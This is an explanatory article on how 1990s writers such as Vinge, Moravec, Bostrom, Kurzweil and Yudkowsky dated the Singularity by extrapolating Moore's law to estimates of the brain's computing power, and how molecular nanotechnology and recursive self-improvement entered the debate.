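# Dating the Singularity in the 1990s: Moore's Law Forecasts and the Challenge from Molecular Nanotechnology

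## What was being dated, and the two technologies involved

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term, and in the 1990s a small group of writers, roboticists, philosophers and programmers tried to predict when the Singularity would happen. Most of them extrapolated the growth in computer power known as Moore's law until it reached an estimate of the human brain's power, and used that date as a guide to when machines would be as capable as people. Some in the same circle thought these dates were too late. They expected molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects with every atom in a chosen place, to cause a sudden jump in computing power that extrapolating from silicon chips would miss.

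### The meanings of "Singularity"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) defined the Singularity by its cause, the technological creation of "entities with greater than human intelligence". Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity; people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, so Vinge based the forecast of a date between 2005 and 2030 mainly on the hardware trend. A comparison between computers and brains bears most directly on the first route. Vinge thought a close partnership between people and computers was probably the easier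 route, and it could in principle exceed human intelligence before any computer matched a brain.

Authors also differed slightly in how much intelligence they required. Vinge required only more than human intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because a single person does many things better than either.

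The event is called a singularity because prediction was expected to fail after it. Vinge borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a place at which a smooth, simple model stops working. Replying to critics in 1998, he reduced the idea to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before. Several of those critics attacked the second statement, and Vinge admitted that he found a more level-headed view of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. Their dispute doesn't affect the forecasts, which date only the first statement.

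Two other ideas are also called the Singularity, and the first is fast technological change in general. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann, in which ever accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

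The other idea is a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date. A hyperbola such as 1/(*T* − *t*) does this, growing without limit as the time *t* approaches the date *T*. Moore's law does not, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially and is still finite at every date. The curve itself therefore doesn't single out a year, and the forecasters needed a second number, the computing power of the brain, to get a date from it. Vinge repeatedly denied having meant that anything becomes infinite, and in lecture notes from a conference, Vinge (2005) listed work on infinite growth curves in population and economic data as an approach "from a very different direction".

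Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted to a mailing list a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* about how the meanings became mixed. According to the letter, after Vinge coined the usage, others tried to calculate the date, while people speculated, half seriously, that machines improving machines would push progress to infinity. The two pursuits then merged, and any graph that went to infinity could pass for a Singularity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, but the fit has nothing to do with anyone becoming more intelligent.

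Which evidence counts toward a date depends on what "singularity" means. Yudkowsky's letter mentions several projections that circulated together: the year computers match the brain, the year materials science reaches the level of single atoms, and the year human lifespan starts to grow by more than a year per year. These are different events, so an error in one projection doesn't affect the others. General acceleration is harder to date, since it has no date until somebody chooses a threshold. Hal Finney, a programmer, saw the difficulty early. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, posted to the mailing list where much of the debate took place, Finney (1996) reported that some members meant a literally infinite rate of progress and others a horizon beyond which earlier people could not understand later life. He pointed out that by the second definition, humanity is arguably already in the middle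 of a singularity, because people from a few thousand years ago would find most present activities incomprehensible.

The looser usage has survived. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, presents the Singularity as the moment when many kinds of accelerating advances might converge. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, one stressing accelerating change, one the limit of prediction and one an "intelligence explosion".

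### Moore's law and its versions

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, made a narrower claim than what is now called Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past a certain point, defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason why this should change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

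Ten years later, Moore (1975) separated this growth into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity should have increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, together about 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better designs that wasted less of the surface. This source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

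The fit with the 1965 forecast was looser than it looked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the memory chip that Intel was preparing in 1975 had about 32,000 components, half the predicted number. Ilkka Tuomi observes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore had also switched his measure from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones without saying so, and that Intel soon withdrew the memory chip.

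The well-known figure of 18 months did not come from Moore. "I never said 18 months," he said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. According to Tuomi, Moore attributed it to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock frequency, the number of cycles a chip runs per second. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* names the Intel executive David House as the source. If this account is right, the figure originally described performance, and writers later applied it to component counts. Memory chips did double at about that pace, as IEEE Spectrum notes, but processors took about two years.

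Tuomi traces how both the doubling time and the quantity said to double changed. The last column of the table shows the growth over a decade for each doubling time.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months | about 1,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |
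| Popular version, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Popular version, early 1990s | Power of a microprocessor | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Popular version, 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months | about 100-fold |

Each step down the table adds an assumption. Inferring speed from the number of components seemed safe at the time because, under a scaling rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. But clock speed is a poor measure of work done. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 needed on average 12 clock cycles per instruction. Moving from the chip to the whole computer adds assumptions about software and other hardware, and moving from there to performance per dollar adds assumptions about the market. Even transistor counts grew less regularly than their reputation suggests. Tuomi found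 that the count on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, nearer every 33 months after the 80386, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

The last version is the useful one for forecasting machine intelligence, because the forecast depends on how much computation a researcher can afford. Bostrom noted that nobody is sure what Moore's law says, and proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because future gains might come from something other than smaller transistors. (Bostrom slightly misdescribes the original, saying that Moore counted transistors per unit of area. Moore counted components per chip and let the chips grow.) The restatement affects the argument about nanotechnology. A computer built by some entirely different method would fall outside a law about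 silicon chips, but it could count as a continuation of a trend in computing power per dollar. The open question would then be whether its computing power per dollar would be on the trend line or far above it.

### Molecular nanotechnology and the assembler

Molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, is the proposed manufacture of objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea widely known with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chipmakers cut finer and finer patterns into a slab of material. The lines on Moore's 1975 chip were 5 micrometres wide, or about 20,000 atoms across. Drexler proposed building products up from molecules instead, with each atom where the design called for one. People who cared about the Singularity took an interest because this might produce computers with working parts of molecular size, which they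 expected to outperform silicon by a very wide margin.

The central device in the scheme is the assembler, a molecular machine that can build other atomically precise machines, including copies of itself. Copying would make the method practical. A single assembler could build almost nothing of visible size in a reasonable time, but if it and its copies kept copying themselves, their number would double each time and there would soon be enough of them for larger work. In the 1990s the assembler existed only as a proposal, and Finney described a chicken and egg problem in which it is very hard to build an assembler without already having one. The device would contain millions of atoms, and Finney doubted that anyone would soon put so many together accurately with large-scale tools, and thought biotechnology or self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, more promising.

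An assembler would not by itself amount to a Singularity. Vinge agreed with Bostrom on this in 1998. He expected that with nanotechnology but no superhuman intelligence, tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. Nanotechnology matters to the dating argument as a possible source of hardware, but the software would still have to be developed.

The word "nanotechnology" has since taken on a much wider meaning. Governments and companies now use it for almost any work on structures between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), including powders and coatings with no molecular machinery in them. It also covers ordinary chips, whose transistors shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s. In this wide sense, the chip progress that Moore's law describes is itself nanotechnology, so the two are not competing. The claim that nanotechnology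 would bring the singularity earlier than the Moore's law dates is only about Drexler's proposal, and growth in the wider field is no evidence that assemblers are near.

### The people and the mailing list

The participants argued in books, papers and personal web pages, but mostly on the Extropians email list. The list was for followers of extropianism, a philosophy associated with Max More that sought to use technology to remove limits on human life and intelligence. Finney, who was sceptical about early nanotechnology, wrote there, as did Dan Clemmensen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was a teenager when his exchanges with Finney began and later became a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson became one of the most persistent critics of Vinge's reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the most careful of the hardware forecasts, drawing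 on an estimate of the brain's computing power by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought such forecasts to a large general readership.

In 1998 Hanson tried to get Vinge's Singularity concept examined properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment, including Drexler, Moravec, Finney and Clemmensen, but not Kurzweil. Thirteen people sent comments, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list.

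The discussion soon strayed from its subject. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity*, Hanson complained that many people expected "big fast change" without agreeing on what it would be or why they expected it. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, told the list that discussions of the idea had usually spread to quite different things. He repeated the two statements and added that they left the world after the Singularity entirely unspecified. Hanson then gave up, conceding in the same thread that it had been a mistake to suppose Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a debate focused.

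## How a date was calculated from Moore's law and an estimate of the brain

Most of the 1990s forecasts combine three numbers: the power of an existing computer, the power of the human brain in the same unit, and the time that computing power takes to double. The unit is usually the basic operation per second, or ops. The forecasters rarely wrote out a formula, but most of their arithmetic follows this one:

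crossing date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ present computer power)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the brain's power to the computer's is the number of doublings the computer needs to match the brain. If the brain is 1,000 times as powerful, the computer needs about ten doublings, which take 10 years if power doubles every year and 15 years if it doubles every 18 months. At the crossing date, a machine can perform as many operations per second as a brain, but people may not know by then what program to run on it.

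### Estimates of the brain's computing power

The brain's computing power was the hardest of these numbers to estimate because nobody can measure it directly. One approach is to count the signals that pass between neurons, the brain's nerve cells. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5 × 10³ synapses (the junctions across which neurons signal to each other), and an average of 100 signals a second at each synapse, with about 5 bits of information in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which Bostrom rounded down to 10¹⁷ ops, using the convention that handling one bit counts as one operation.

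Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the background noise, which suggests that many signals are redundant. But neurons can also respond to the exact timing of their inputs, and tracking time in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would multiply the figure by ten. Bostrom left the figure unchanged because he thought the other numbers in his calculation were already too high.

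Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, also counted signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, instead started with a piece of the brain whose job a computer could already do: the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

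This is a thousandth of Bostrom's figure, and it allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

The weakest step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ ops. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch raised the estimate tenfold.

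*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which begins with comments by Hanson (1998), appeared in the same journal as Moravec's 1998 article. In it, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected that the retina is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing. Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, by which the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He took this to mean that Moravec's estimate was too low, but a smaller ratio gives a lower figure, 10¹² to 10¹³ ops. Sandberg also made his own estimate, which does support a higher figure. He treated the cortex as about 10⁸ small columns of neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ links that each carry about 100 pulses a second, which gives 10¹⁶ ops.

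Moravec replied that volume is the fairer measure, because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and both use the same amount of the body's resources. He accepted that the retina might be unusual, but didn't know in which direction. The estimate of 10¹⁴ would be too high if the retina packs in more computing than other tissue, as it may, since vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin and transparent. But the rest of the brain, free of those constraints, may have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

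Moravec also looked for support in chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equal at chess to a general-purpose computer of about 3 × 10¹² ops, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal in strength, so the two figures agree if Kasparov's brain plays chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Moravec called that plausible but had no independent measurement of it, so the comparison adds little support for the brain estimate.

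Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of molecular nanotechnology, used the brain's energy supply to set a limit on its computing power. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) starts from the brain's consumption of about 25 watts and allows 10 watts for useful computation. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about 1 millimetre, from one gap in the insulation to the next. Each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of the fibre's membrane, which acts as a capacitor. With a capacitance *C* of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage *V* of 0.11 volts, the energy per jump, ½*CV*², is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts can supply at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

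To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses along a signal's path, which textbooks did not give. He estimated it from the time people take to recognize an image, about 100 milliseconds. A synapse takes about 1 millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so one jump is worth about one synapse operation. Merkle compared the result with a synapse count of 10¹⁶ and with his own version of the retina calculation, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and concluded that the brain's power lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ ops. The energy limit doesn't require knowing what neurons compute, but the distance between synapses is a rough guess.

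The range of estimates has hardly narrowed since. More than twenty years after Moravec's article, a review for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal part) per second plausible. The review judged that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. It gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently.

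### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² ops. He used two doubling times, the popular 18 months and the 12 months that the most recent data suggested. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ ops makes the brain about 67 times as powerful as that supercomputer, so matching it would take about 6.1 doublings (log₂ 67). Counted from the end of 1997, those doublings would be complete in early 2004 at 12 months each, or in early 2007 at 18 months each. Bostrom's printed dates are 2004 and 2008.

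For the brain estimate based on synapse count, 10¹⁷ ops, the ratio is about 67,000, or 16 doublings. The formula then gives 2014 and 2022, but Bostrom printed 2015 and 2024. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the exact product of his inputs, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops, takes 17.3 doublings and gives the dates he printed.

The table applies the formula to the same supercomputer with four of the brain estimates. The last column uses the doubling time that Moore forecast in 1975, which Bostrom did not use.

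| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops (Moravec, from the retina) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ ops (Merkle, from energy) | 10.4 | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ ops (Kurzweil, from connections) | 13.7 | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁷ ops (Bostrom, from synapses) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |

A large error in the brain estimate changes the date only slightly. A tenfold error changes the number of doublings by log₂ 10, or 3.3, which, as Bostrom pointed out, amounts to three to five years. Even the thousandfold gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ moves the date by only 10 to 15 years. Forecasters could therefore disagree widely about the brain and still arrive at dates in the same few decades.

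An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when computers are many doublings short of the brain's estimated power, because the error applies to each doubling. Over 16 doublings, adding six months to the doubling time delays the date by eight years. The doubling time also has to hold for the whole period, and Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012. Both of his dates for the 10¹⁷ estimate fall after that. For dates that late, he thought forecasters would have to study what is physically feasible, which doesn't tell them when it will happen.

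Bostrom also considered memory. Computers have historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he found that a simulated brain would probably not need more than that, so his forecast depended on speed. He concluded that hardware equal to the brain would probably exist by 2025 and possibly as early as 2004. These dates are for the world's best supercomputer, which AI researchers would not necessarily be able to use, so he allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get a machine of the same power.

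### What each forecaster dated

Moravec had considered the cost of the machine from the start. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Finney quoted the prediction in an October 1997 reply to Yudkowsky, who had recalled an earlier Moravec calculation that gave 2035. Moravec's two dates are one forecast at two prices. The supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as the personal computer, so getting the same power at the lower price takes 13.3 doublings of computing power per dollar, or one every 18 months over the twenty years between the dates.

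By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ ops. This alone should have delayed the dates by about five years, but computers had improved faster than he expected. By his account, their power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He put the largest supercomputers within a factor of a hundred of the brain and thought their successors "a decade hence" would be more than powerful enough. He didn't expect anyone to use them to run a humanlike machine, since a computer costing tens of millions of dollars had better uses than doing one person's work. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000. He expected such computers in the 2020s and thought home computers would reach 10¹⁴ ops before 2030.

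These are all dates for hardware, and Moravec's dates for machines that would think like people are later. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, with abilities comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He derived the schedule by matching each animal's brain to the expected growth in computer power, and admitted that it was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from about the same time, he expected robots with computers of 10¹⁴ ops to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His dates for human-level AI are thus one to three decades later than his date for cheap hardware.

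Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is for the Singularity itself, and he didn't calculate it from a brain estimate and a doubling time. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the symposium paper, Vinge (1993) mentions a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted an estimate by Moravec that hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range.

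A minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, or about ten doublings. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as 10¹⁰. By the formula, closing that gap would take 33 doublings of 18 months each, or about 50 years. Vinge thought instead that if this second minority was right, the Singularity might never happen, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s.

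Kurzweil set out his dates in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 report on the book in the Christian Science Monitor, he expected that between 2020 and 2025 it would become possible to scan an entire human brain, and a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power. The newspaper gave that power as 20 billion calculations per second, a millionth of Kurzweil's figure. In his 2001 essay he expected supercomputers to reach the brain's power by 2010 and personal computers around 2020, although the essay's mathematical model gives 2023 for a $1,000 machine.

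In Kurzweil's model, unlike in Moore's law, the doubling time keeps shrinking. He fitted the model to the computing power that $1,000 had bought during the twentieth century. On his curve, the doubling time falls from a little over 14 months in 2000 to about 11 months in 2023. Kurzweil also assumed that neural network calculations would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, particularly on specialized analog circuits. Without that assumption, the date would be about six years later by his own conversion, close to 2029.

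Kurzweil had given the 2020 date before the 1999 book. In a June 1995 talk, reproduced in *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he predicted that a standard personal computer would match the brain in 2020, "in accordance with Moore's law". An 18-month doubling time is too slow for this. He expected the standard computer of 2010 to run at 10¹¹ instructions a second. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020 would take nearly 18 doublings, and ten years at 18 months each allow fewer than seven. Kurzweil argued that machines for simulating neurons would gain from denser chips as well as faster ones. Counting both gains gives about 13 doublings, which is still too few unless a neural calculation also takes much less computing than an ordinary instruction.

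Kurzweil gave separate dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. In the 1995 talk, he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2030, after scientists had mapped the brain's neurons. The publisher of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* traces his better-known prediction of 2029 to his books of 1999 and 2005. The 2005 book puts the Singularity in the 2040s, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. By then, the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. Vinge defined the Singularity differently, and by his definition Kurzweil's would arrive around 2030, because Kurzweil expected machines that reached human-level intelligence to surpass it almost automatically.

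Bostrom made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. This date includes time to develop the software and to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The table below lists the different events separately.

| Forecaster | Supercomputer equal to the brain | $1,000 computer equal to the brain | Human-level AI | Superhuman intelligence or Singularity |
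|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | before 2010 | by 2030 | | |
| Vinge, 1993 | | | | 2005–2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | | | case for a date by about 2033 |
| Moravec, 1998 and after | about 2008 | 2020s | about 2038 to 2050 | |
| Kurzweil, 1995–2005 | by 2010 | 2020–2023 | 2029 or 2030 | 2040s, in his own sense |

### The missing software

Choosing a brain estimate involves an assumption about software. With 10¹⁷ ops, a program could simulate every neuron in a simplified form, and its designers would need to know how neurons work and how they are connected. With 10¹⁴ ops, the program would have to replace each group of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job using less computation, so the designers would also need to know what each group does. Bostrom recognized that unless researchers could work out these replacements before they built a whole artificial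 brain, they would find them only after human-level AI existed. In that case, the dates of 2004 to 2008 could not apply to the first such machine.

Bostrom expected neuroscience to provide the missing software. An artificial brain would need rules for learning, a suitable initial structure and a stream of experience, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could supply. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, would work well for large networks, though it later did. But he thought that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules and that scientists were close to finding them. He worried more about the initial structure, because researchers would have to copy an enormous amount of detail if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inherited wiring.

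Experiments suggested that the cortex is flexible. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species, and the human brain evolved its advantage over other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed wiring. Bostrom concluded that researchers might need to learn only a limited amount about the brain, and guessed that they would know enough by 2012.

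Bostrom called the underlying figure of fifteen years "a wild guess". The evidence about the cortex concerns how much there is to discover, not how quickly anyone will discover it. He based his estimate of the speed on recent history. Computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982, and fifteen years later it was an active field with better instruments on the way.

Moravec had a more general reason to expect software to keep up. He argued that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because the computers it ran on had not become faster. Computing became far cheaper over those decades, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, so a typical program still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and computers began to read print, recognize speech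 and steer vehicles across the country. If hardware had been holding software back, human-level programs might follow soon after human-level hardware, and the crossing date would be a reasonable guide to the date of human-level AI.

Hanson questioned both parts of this argument. If progress depended on the computing power available to a typical researcher, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the most powerful machine that any researcher had, Moravec needed to show how powerful those machines were between 1960 and 1990. Hanson also thought Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they believed computer speed limited progress there. They chose problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and there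 is no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow computer speed.

Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a computer that performs 10⁸ instructions a second in the first year, and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in year 20, and AI arrives that year. If the same budget instead pays for ten researchers with a supercomputer each, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because AI requires much trial and error and some luck. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since the date now depended on the number of researchers and how many attempts they needed. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without those numbers, and nobody in the exchange could supply them. Moravec still maintained that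 computing power was the limiting factor under the conditions of the time, though he agreed that other obstacles would appear if researchers suddenly received far more of it.

Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second and had produced little. Duch argued that machines needed the right structure as well as speed, and that researchers did not yet know how to represent complex knowledge or give a machine common sense. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most people in AI believed. He argued that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, although its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, and that AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

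The other forecasters also treated hardware as only part of the problem. Kurzweil called it a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected engineers to copy the software from scans of the brain, which required a separate forecast of scanning technology. Vinge expected many false starts in writing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. On this view, the date when hardware matches the brain is closer to an earliest date for such machines than to a best estimate.

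The Open Philanthropy review points out that a machine learning system needs computing power for training as well as for running afterwards, and training means running the system a very large number of times. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A computer that could run a finished artificial brain at normal speed might therefore still be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time. The 1990s estimates cover only running a brain, and each additional factor of ten in computing power for training would delay the date by another 3.3 doublings.

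## How human-level computers were supposed to lead to runaway progress

A computer as powerful as a brain, even with the right program, would only match people, which falls short of a Singularity in Vinge's sense. Forecasters argued that feedback would then lead to one. Computers improve because people do research on them. If computers did that research themselves, each improvement would help produce the next.

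Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, but people can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought that computers able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar jump. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress but doesn't give a rate, which Yudkowsky and Moravec each tried to supply.

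### Yudkowsky's halving series

In November 1996 Hanson pointed out on the Extropians list that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research it will double every two subjective years, meaning two years as the computers experience them. He concluded that computing power would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and thought it would outpace any increase in difficulty. Two days later, in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", that expanded the argument.

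The four years are the sum of a series. The first doubling after human equivalence takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed and the computers are 2ⁿ times as fast. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into the four years.

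The sum is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nothing else takes time. If manufacturing the new chips added three months to each doubling, for example, no doubling could take less than three months, and growth would settle into an ordinary exponential.

Yudkowsky gave different dates at different times. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) used a doubling time of 18 months, which makes the series add up to three years. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ ops and computers of the time at 10¹² ops, and arrived at "approximately 2025". The crossing-date formula reproduces this, since a factor of 10⁵ is 16.6 doublings, which take about 25 years and end in late 2021. Adding three years gives late 2024.

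By September 1998 the essay had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035. The date of 2021 comes from a later text. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens by asking what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a passage from the essay that begins with the same question. In it, Yudkowsky tells readers to take current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and says "the numbers match in: 2021". In that year, computers would match the brain's raw processing power. The halving series would put infinite computing power four years later, in 2025.

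| Version | Doubling time | Computers match humans | Computing power becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| List message, 16 November 1996 | 2 years | no date | 4 years later |
| Letter, 28 November 1996 | 18 months | late 2021 (calculated) | about 2025 |
| Essay, as quoted in September 1998 | 2 years | about 2035 | about 2039 (calculated) |
| Essay, as quoted in October 2005 | 2 years | 2021 | 2025 (calculated) |

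The series adds only three or four years to any crossing date. The dates in the last column differ by 14 years because the crossing dates do, so the runaway argument had little effect on the predicted year. But it mattered because it turned a forecast about hardware into a forecast of the Singularity.

### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, expressed the same feedback as differential equations. In these, *W* is the world's knowledge, *V* is the memory and speed of computers, and *t* is time. Moravec chose the units so that all the constants disappear. The first equation relates computers to knowledge:

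*V* = exp(*W*)

Each added unit of knowledge therefore multiplies computer power by the same factor. Moravec was thinking of inventions that work independently. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful.

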